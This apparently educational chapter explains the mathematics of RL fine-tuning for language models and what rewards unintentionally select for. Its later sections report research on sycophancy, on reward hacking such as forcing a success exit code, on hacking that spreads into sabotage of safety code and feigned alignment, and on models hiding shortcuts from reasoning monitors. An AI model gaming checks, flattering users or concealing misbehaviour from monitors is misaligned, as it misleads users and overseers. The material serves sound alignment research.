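If the only aim is to maximise average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this is true even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A model asked for a poem would write the same one every time. The paper cites milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation, story writing and other tasks, where the text became less varied and less fluent.

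RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before RL. If p₀ is the reference model's probability for an answer and p is the new model's, the objective becomes

J = Σ p r − β Σ p ln(p/p₀)

The second sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the reference, and β sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given divergence.

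To find the best policy, first move the reward inside the logarithm, using r = β ln e^(r/β):

J = −β Σ p ln( p / (p₀ e^(r/β)) )

The products p₀ e^(r/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total, and define p* = p₀ e^(r/β) / Z, which is a proper set of probabilities. Substituting it gives

J = β ln Z − β Σ p ln(p/p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is lowest when p = p*, which is also when J is highest. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

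In the Australia example, let the right answer earn 1 and everything else 0, with β = 0.5. The probability of "Canberra" is multiplied by e², or 7.39, which gives 1.85. The other three stay at a total of 0.75. Dividing by the sum of 2.60 gives 0.71 for "Canberra". The score can also make one wrong answer worse than another, which example answers cannot do. The last row of this table shows the effect of a reward of −1 for "Sydney":

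| Policy | "Canberra" | Quiz question | "Sydney" | Chatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Optimum, 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for the rest | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Optimum, with −1 for "Sydney" | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With the simple reward, the probabilities of the three wrong continuations shrink by the same factor, so a quiz question is still twice as likely as "Sydney". A larger β means less change. The probability of "Canberra" would reach 0.9999 with β = 0.1, but only 0.48 with β = 1.

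The same formula is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3's developers used to train on pairs of answers without a reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r = β ln(p*/p₀) + β ln Z. When the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, the β ln Z terms cancel, leaving only probabilities that language models can calculate. Developers can then adjust the model directly until its probabilities fit the labellers' choices.

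### RL as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and e^(r/β) acts as the strength of the evidence for each answer. In the Australia example, the odds on "Canberra" start at 1 to 3, and the reward multiplies them by 7.39, which raises them to about 2.5 to 1. An atlas layout in the prompt shifted the odds between careful and careless writers in the same way, by multiplying them.

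On this view, RLHF works because of the penalty. Without it, RL makes the text degenerate. Some methods that aim at a target distribution also work about as well as RLHF without using RL. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They prefer to separate the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if the target is the original model's distribution with all text containing curse words removed, a program can discard answers that contain them and sample again, with no training.

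The mathematics is sound and older than language models, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes in giving a similar proof. But it describes the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop well short of that policy, or the model may be unable to represent it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain a regularity in earlier experiments, where reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Their account also gives little guidance on choices such as the value of β, which determines how strong the "evidence" is and which developers set for practical reasons.

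The penalty may also matter less in practice than the argument implies. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The penalty can raise the reward model's score at the same distance, but without producing more of what people want.

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert's explanation is that training runs have become longer and that checkers are harder to exploit than reward models. Without the penalty, the optimum no longer depends on the starting probabilities, so the Bayesian formula does not apply. Others keep a penalty but replace the reference model during training. A second full update from the new reference counts the same evidence twice, which a Bayesian would not do. In the Australia example, it would raise the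 probability of "Canberra" from 0.71 to 0.95.

### Why RL starts from a pretrained model

The optimum multiplies each starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. An answer with a tiny probability could in theory become common if β were small enough, but the model would first have to write it during training. If a right answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

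| Probability of a right answer | Chance of at least one in eight | Average number of groups until one appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

An untrained network would be at a far greater disadvantage. If it gave every token in a vocabulary of 250,624 the same probability, it would produce the two tokens needed to answer "Canberra" and stop about once in 63 billion attempts. A correct solution of even 20 tokens would almost never appear. Pretraining raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.25, which is high enough for RL to sample the answer often and reinforce it.

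The same problem can occur with a pretrained model, which is why some of Berglund and colleagues' models never found the larger reward for replying in German. According to Lambert, many developers therefore test the starting model and train only on problems it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Starting with SFT can also help, because it makes usable answers more likely.

Even if a model is unlikely to solve a hard problem at the start of a run, methods it learns on easier problems can make the hard one solvable later. Researchers disagree about how much this can add to what the model could already do.

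### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of RL without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to following this format. The researchers used no reward model for reasoning tasks because they had found that models tend to learn to exploit one in long RL runs.

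Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. If the chance of success on every question had stayed at one in a million, the whole run would have produced about five correct answers. The base model started much higher, with 15.6 percent accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For a question with that success rate, 93 percent of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer.

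By the end of training, accuracy on the AIME had risen to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The run used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point.

The answers also became much longer, although length was not part of the reward. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. An intermediate version interrupted one solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then began re-evaluating it. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can develop reasoning strategies if it has hard questions and a reliable checker. They also suggest that SFT on human solutions can hold a model back, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering.

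But the base model had probably seen such reasoning before. Its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues say allowed it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. The text also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though the researchers did not add these deliberately. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL can work without an SFT stage, but it does not show that RL can work on a model that has never seen example answers.

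*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied RL directly to a range of other open base models and reported higher accuracy and longer answers. The results depended on the base model's existing abilities, the design of the reward and the difficulty of the questions.

R1-Zero was not a good general assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added two rounds of SFT. Guo and colleagues put the first SFT set at thousands of examples, far fewer than the 100,000 or more that Lambert gives. They tested the model after each stage:

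| Test | R1-Zero | After first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers in conversation) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The first RL stage relied mainly on checkers. It raised the mathematics score by 15 points and barely changed how well the model followed instructions. The final RL stage added the reward models for helpfulness and safety. The largest gain was in conversation, and mathematics changed little. These results fit what each kind of reward measures, but the stages also used different prompts, and the model had less room to improve in mathematics by the end.

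Part of the gain in conversation may come from the training resembling the tests. On ArenaHard, another test of conversational answers, the final stage raised the score from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek-V3 had made the comparisons for the helpfulness reward model using ArenaHard's own prompt format.

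## What rewards encourage, intended and unintended

The program in the Australia example gave 1 to "Canberra" and 0 to everything else. A more lenient grader might give "Sydney" 0.8, because it is a clear answer and names a large Australian city. With β = 0.5, as before, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the starting probability of "Canberra" by e², or 7.39, and that of "Sydney" by e^1.6, or 4.95. After rescaling, "Canberra" rises from 0.25 to 0.55, and "Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.29. The grader ranks the two answers correctly, but the model still answers "Sydney" more often than before training.

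### The covariance of trait and reward

If w = 1/β is the weight on reward, the optimum is p = p₀ e^(wr) / Z. As w rises, ln p changes at the rate r − r̄, where r̄ is the model's current average reward. The r comes from the exponent and the r̄ from ln Z. The probability p therefore changes at the rate p(r − r̄), so an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the current average, even if a better answer exists.

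Now let t be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The share of answers with the trait is s = Σ p t, and it changes at the rate

ds/dw = Σ p t (r − r̄) = cov(t, r)

This rate is the covariance of trait and reward, which is positive when answers with the trait score higher on average than answers without it. For a trait that is either present or absent, it equals s(1 − s) times the gap between those two averages, where s is the share of answers with the trait. "Sydney" starts with a share of 0.20 and a score of 0.80, while the other continuations average 0.31, so its initial rate is 0.20 × (1 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.31), or about 0.08.

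The rate changes as training proceeds, because the average reward rises:

| Weight on reward | "Canberra" | Quiz question | "Sydney" | Chatter | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

"Sydney" peaks at a weight of about 2.2, where the average reward is 0.8, and then declines. At first it competes mainly with continuations that are not answers, and later mainly with "Canberra".

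Biologists know this relationship as part of the Price equation, which describes how selection and other factors change the average of a trait in a population. They usually apply it to numerical traits such as height. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann derives a version for categories such as colour, which tracks the whole distribution of types, as the table does.

### Traits that nobody scored

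A trait can spread even if the grader ignores it. The strict program, for example, rewards only "Canberra". If 40 percent of the "Canberra" answers end with an exclamation mark, compared with 20 percent of the other continuations, exclamation marks start with a share of 0.25 and a covariance with reward of 0.0375. At β = 0.5 their share reaches 0.34, because right answers, which are more likely to end with an exclamation mark, have become more common.

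A covariance of this kind splits into parts. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus b for an exclamation mark, then

cov(t, r) = cov(t, right answer) + b × var(t)

where var(t) is the variance of the trait, here 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The first part is what exclamation marks gain from the answers they accompany, and the second is what they gain from the grader directly. A deduction of 0.2 for each exclamation mark would make the second part −0.0375 and stop the initial spread. Developers can also remove the first part by balancing the data, as DeepSeek did when it matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers.

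This arithmetic assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, a gradient step on one answer also affects others, so training on answers that don't show a trait can still make the trait more common. Let k(y) be the amount by which a small step towards answer y would raise the trait's share on some set of prompts, not necessarily the training prompts. The policy gradient averages such steps, weighted by reward, and the average of k over the model's own answers is zero. To a first approximation, the trait's share therefore changes in proportion to cov(k, r).

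*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a covariance of this form to study how a judge's hidden traits can reach a student model that receives only one number per answer. The researchers trained pairs of students from the same starting point, with a different judge scoring each. The two judges rewarded mostly the same things, and these shared effects nearly cancelled in the comparison. The trait accounted for only 0.4 to 4 percent of the judges' total effect, but the covariance still detected it. The formula is reliable only for the first step, because over the 80 steps of training the two students diverged and produced different answers, and the optimiser rescaled the gradient.

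Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper turns this way of thinking into a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures behind a change in how common a trait is. Developers need to know why a trait has spread to decide what to fix. In the punctuation example, they would change the grader if it was biased, or the data if the association was accidental. Arguments about why misaligned traits might spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and measurements would let researchers test them against each other. The team checked the framework on several RL pipelines and models, and applied it to anti-scheming training, which is meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals.

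A trait's initial frequency also matters, since s(1 − s) is tiny when the trait is rare. One rare trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of about the task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when reward-seeking would dominate. The rarer it was initially, the more varied the training had to be for it to dominate, and the boundary between dominating and not dominating was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whether this pattern holds in real models is a hypothesis, and vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in Olmo 3.

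### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was among the first unintended traits that researchers traced to the reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it, and repeated the user's mistakes.

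To look for the cause, the researchers took about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model labelled how the two answers differed, and the researchers calculated which differences predicted the choice. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both traits.

The reward model used for Claude 2 had learned the same preference. In a test on common misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer above a brief truthful one 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the sycophantic answer below a truthful one that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. RL increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. The language model was already sycophantic when RL began, so the human comparisons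 cannot be the only source of the behaviour.

A slight preference among the people comparing answers can have a large effect on the model. Suppose that, other things being equal, an answer that agrees with the user wins 55 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁴, or about 55. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 98 percent of the time.

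Later models are still sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as better, so a company that trains on its users' ratings would still reward sycophancy.

### Reward hacking that spreads

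Flattery is unlikely to sway an automated checker, but a model can still cheat it through reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. They taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then applied RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training and knew to be exploitable. One hack made the program exit with the code for success before any test could fail.

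At about the point in training when the model learned to hack, its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour worsened sharply. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. The coding rewards did not depend on any of this misbehaviour. Both this result and the emergent misalignment that follows SFT on insecure code fit Marks and colleagues' account, in which training on cheating makes the assistant more like a character who would cheat. In the terms used above, a step towards a hack had a positive k for sabotage.

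Ordinary RLHF afterwards only partly corrected the model's behaviour. The model behaved well in chat-style tests, which resembled the RLHF prompts, but still misbehaved when working as an agent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacks, using more varied prompts in the safety training, and inoculation prompting.

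Inoculation prompting, the least intuitive of these methods, adds a line to the prompt during RL that permits hacking. The model then hacked more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misalignment was 75 to 90 percent lower. The reward for hacking stayed the same, but the added line changed what a hack meant, since a model that exploits a test with permission is following instructions. Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for insecure code, worked in the same way. The method protects against the spread of misbehaviour but does not stop the hacking itself, so it suits developers who cannot find every flaw in their checkers.

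How readily hacking spreads to other behaviour seems to depend on the model and the setup. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 on programming-contest problems, using open models in two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models consistently learned to hack but developed the wider misbehaviour less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes hacking without severe misalignment when RL was the only training. In most of MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, the models were first trained on text about hacks, which may have shaped what they associated with hacking.

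### Penalties that teach concealment

The obvious response to reward hacking is to deduct points for it, but a deduction acts only on what the monitor detects. Suppose a model works honestly half the time, takes a shortcut openly 40 percent of the time and takes one silently 10 percent of the time. Honest work earns 0.4 on average, because it sometimes fails. A shortcut earns 1, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning deducts 1 if the reasoning mentions it. At a weight of 2, the optimum is:

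| Behaviour | Net reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Open shortcut | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Silent shortcut | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In these invented figures, the model still takes shortcuts about half the time. A developer who counted only open shortcuts would think the penalty had worked, because those fall by more than half.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning is useful for finding misbehaviour only while the reward does not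 depend on what it contains.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating.

Smaller models also learn to evade penalties. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters with a flawed reward and a monitor that made systematic errors. Penalising the answers the monitor flagged taught the models to hack the reward in ways it missed. Leaving flagged answers out of training also failed, because the undetected hacks were still rewarded.

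Cloud's alternative keeps the flagged answers but confines their gradient steps to a set of extra parameters, which the developers delete after training. Since the monitor never affects the reward, the model isn't rewarded for evading it. Deleting the parameters reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour and kept the gains on the intended tasks. The method also worked when Qwen3-32B learned by imitating other models' transcripts that contained reward hacking, though that test didn't use RL.

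### Rewarding good behaviour on purpose

If rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can encourage others, rewarding good behaviour might also have broad effects. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), using fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, with a rubric for each.

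In one scenario, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and cannot find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards the model for plainly retracting the claim, inventing no new citations and giving only evidence the user can check. In another, a warehouse wants brighter lights on 620 robots within 50 minutes, for a visit by important guests. The rubric scores the least risky plan that works higher than a software update to the whole fleet.

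The researchers replaced 5 percent of an ordinary RL mixture with this material and compared the resulting model with one given equal training on the ordinary mixture alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The more informative comparison used 53 other evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

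The 53 successes are not independent of one another. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations tended to rise and fall together, though only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. The researchers take this as a sign that the evaluations partly measure shared tendencies, which would also explain why training on a few traits could improve so many scores. The margins of error reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

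As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but scored it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the scores.

To see how far the effect extends, the researchers limited the 5 percent to conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions, the gain from 0.840 to 0.877 could have been due to chance. In the reverse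 experiment, a model whose beneficial-trait data contained nothing about health or science still improved on health evaluations.

The reward also had the side effect of making the model refuse more often. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Refusing more often improves some safety scores even when the model's judgement is no better, so the researchers also looked only at cases where neither model refused. In those cases, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also didn't lose ability, and its score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 0.234 to 0.305.

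Learning to recognise tests probably does not explain all of the model's improvement, because the improvement was not confined to artificial prompts. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of those. The average gain on these evaluations was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set, so the artificial prompts may exaggerate the improvement.

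### Resistance to later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training by prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the training had made the model harder to steer towards harm but not harder to steer in general.

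They then fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had not been through RL. The scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

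Fine-tuning made both models give worse medical advice, as intended, but the trait-trained model's behaviour on other subjects deteriorated much less. The comparison doesn't show whether the traits were responsible, because the other model had no RL, and a long run of ordinary RL might have given the same protection. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that RL may entrench a persona more deeply than a few steps of SFT do, in which case it could also entrench a harmful one.

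OpenAI did not publish its environments or training data. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the work with open models and data that the two generated themselves. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, for a total of about 51,000 answers. The main results held up. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training and on separate alignment tests, and it became more resistant to harmful persona prompts.

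The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are compatible with the covariance rule. If nearly all of a model's answers already show a trait, or if the rubric gives good and mediocre answers similar scores, the covariance is close to zero, so RL has little to select.

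## The three signals compared as updates to the same model

Pretraining, SFT and RL all use the same kind of step. Developers take a text y, calculate the direction that would make the model more likely to write it, and multiply that direction by a weight w:

change in parameters = learning rate × average of w(y) ∇ln p(y)

Pretraining and SFT both give the gradient a weight of 1, but the text comes from people at large in pretraining and from a chosen demonstrator in SFT. In RL, the model writes the text and the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also compared several post-training methods by data source and gradient weight. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) similarly treats SFT as RL on a teacher's text with the advantage fixed at 1.

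| | Pretraining | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | People at large, with some synthetic text | A chosen person or model | The model in training |
| Label | The next token | Every token of the example answer | A score, usually one per answer |
| Amount of data | 5 to 50 trillion tokens | About 1,000 to 1 million examples | 5.3 million answers for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| Main cost | Computation | Obtaining good answers | Generating and scoring answers |
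| Typical failure | Continuing the document instead of answering | Stating facts the model lacks; compounding errors | Exploiting flaws in the scoring |

If every answer has a weight of 1, a model learns nothing on average from training on its own answers, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average RL gradient unchanged. In practice, such training can do harm. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sampling answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuning the same model on them. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This may be because each finite batch differs a little from the average, so training on it changes the model, and the remaining answers then come from an outdated version.

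Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can also be written as RL on the model's own answers. The reward is 1/p(y) for an answer that matches the example and 0 for any other. In the Australia example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.25, so its reward is 4. An example answer with a probability of 0.001 would have a reward of 1,000. The reward is therefore largest for the example answers the model is least likely to write, including facts it has not learned. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability to offset this.

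### Covering the target or concentrating on part of it

SFT and penalised RL both move the model towards a target distribution, but they measure the distance in opposite directions. With q for the target and p for the model, the two measures are:

forward KL = Σ q ln(q/p)

reverse KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

SFT minimises forward KL to the demonstrator's distribution, for the same reason that pretraining minimises it to the frequencies in the text. Penalised RL minimises reverse KL to the distribution obtained by multiplying each starting probability by e^(r/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this holds even if the model cannot represent that distribution exactly.

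The direction matters when the model cannot match the target. Suppose the prompt asks for a European capital and its country. The target gives "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" a probability of 0.495 each, and "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" 0.005 each. A deliberately limited model has to choose the city and the country independently. It can give each city and each country a probability of one half, or it can choose Paris 99 percent of the time and France 99 percent of the time:

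| Model | "Paris, France" | "Rome, Italy" | Mismatched pairs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both peaks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Concentrates on one | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 3.87 | 0.68 |

Forward KL is an average over the target's answers, so it rises steeply if the model almost never writes "Rome, Italy". The model that covers both peaks has the lowest possible forward KL, although half of its answers are wrong. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers. Mismatched pairs raise it greatly, while leaving out Rome adds only about ln 2 (0.69), so the concentrated model's reverse KL is close to the lowest possible. Lambert calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking.

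A real language model chooses the country after writing the city, so it could match this target exactly. Both measures would then be zero, and the direction would make no difference. Limits of this kind matter for more complicated targets that a network can only approximate.

The target can also be narrow. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against explaining narrow outputs solely by the direction of the KL divergence. The target divides a difference in reward by β and exponentiates the result, so with β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even a model that matched this target exactly would nearly always give the same answer.

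If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. If "Canberra" starts at 0.24 and "It's Canberra" at 0.01, the odds remain 24 to 1 for any β. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that, in general, a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of their starting ratio. For β = 0.5, that is 0.5 × ln 24, or 1.59. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same relationship to increase variety. Their method adds a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely writes, so that the target gives all good answers equal probability. In this example, the bonus would be 1.59. They report more varied output with no loss of quality.

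Dymetman examines right-or-wrong rewards. Without a penalty, every distribution over correct answers gets the maximum reward, whether it covers all of them or only one. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. In one example, the original model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

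A real model may not be able to remove every wrong answer while keeping this variety. Dymetman compares two candidates. One nearly preserves the filtered proportions but is wrong 7 percent of the time, and the other puts 88 percent on a single correct answer and is wrong 2 percent of the time. If we calculate the penalised objective for both, the concentrated candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. A weaker penalty favours small gains in accuracy over variety, even though the ideal target would keep both.

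### How much information each signal carries

A right-or-wrong score carries its maximum of 1 bit only if the model is right half the time. It carries 0.81 bits on average at a success rate of 25 percent, and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. An example answer of 500 tokens, each with a loss of 1 nat, carries 500 / ln 2, or about 720 bits. Many of those bits specify word choice between synonyms, sentence order and other details that don't affect whether the answer is right.

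Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests whether RL needs to store so little information. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original parameters fixed and adds a correction to its matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold most of those parameters. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices whose width is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 correction to it needs only 8,192 numbers.

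In RL on mathematics problems, a rank-1 correction to Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as training all the parameters. The experiment used Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves performance on mathematics, which would make it harder to tell what RL had added. In SFT on two large datasets, low-rank corrections kept up with training all the parameters at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

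Estimates of the information in each signal fit these results. One of the RL runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its scores carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 correction had about 3 million parameters, and earlier work suggests that a network can store 2 bits per parameter, which gives a capacity of about 6 million bits. For SFT, the article estimates that text typically carries about 1 bit per token. At that rate, 12,000 answers of 500 tokens would fill that capacity.

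These are estimates of how much information a model could absorb. As Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, the supervised figure measures perfect memorisation, and learning that carries over to new text may need much less information. The limit of about 1 bit per answer applies to policy-gradient methods with a single final score, and other forms of RL could extract more. Even a little information can change behaviour a great deal, because it selects among things a pretrained model can already write.

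Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this further with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared RL and SFT with very small corrections:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can work with just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, because features that help an answer succeed correlate with the reward, while irrelevant ones cancel out over many samples. SFT has no reward, so the model has to fit the irrelevant details as well.

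Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning the expected format. In another comparison, the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2 percent, based on a different team's tests. But on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, training 13 parameters with RL raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent when RL trained all of them. The comparison with SFT changes both the training method and the source of the answers, since SFT used answers that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that SFT on a model's own output might behave differently.

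### Methods that cross the boundaries

*LaViDa-R1* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, derives the gradients of SFT, GRPO, preference training and fine-tuning on a model's best answers, and finds that they have the same form but different weights. Several methods take their text from the source used by one signal and weight it as another signal would.

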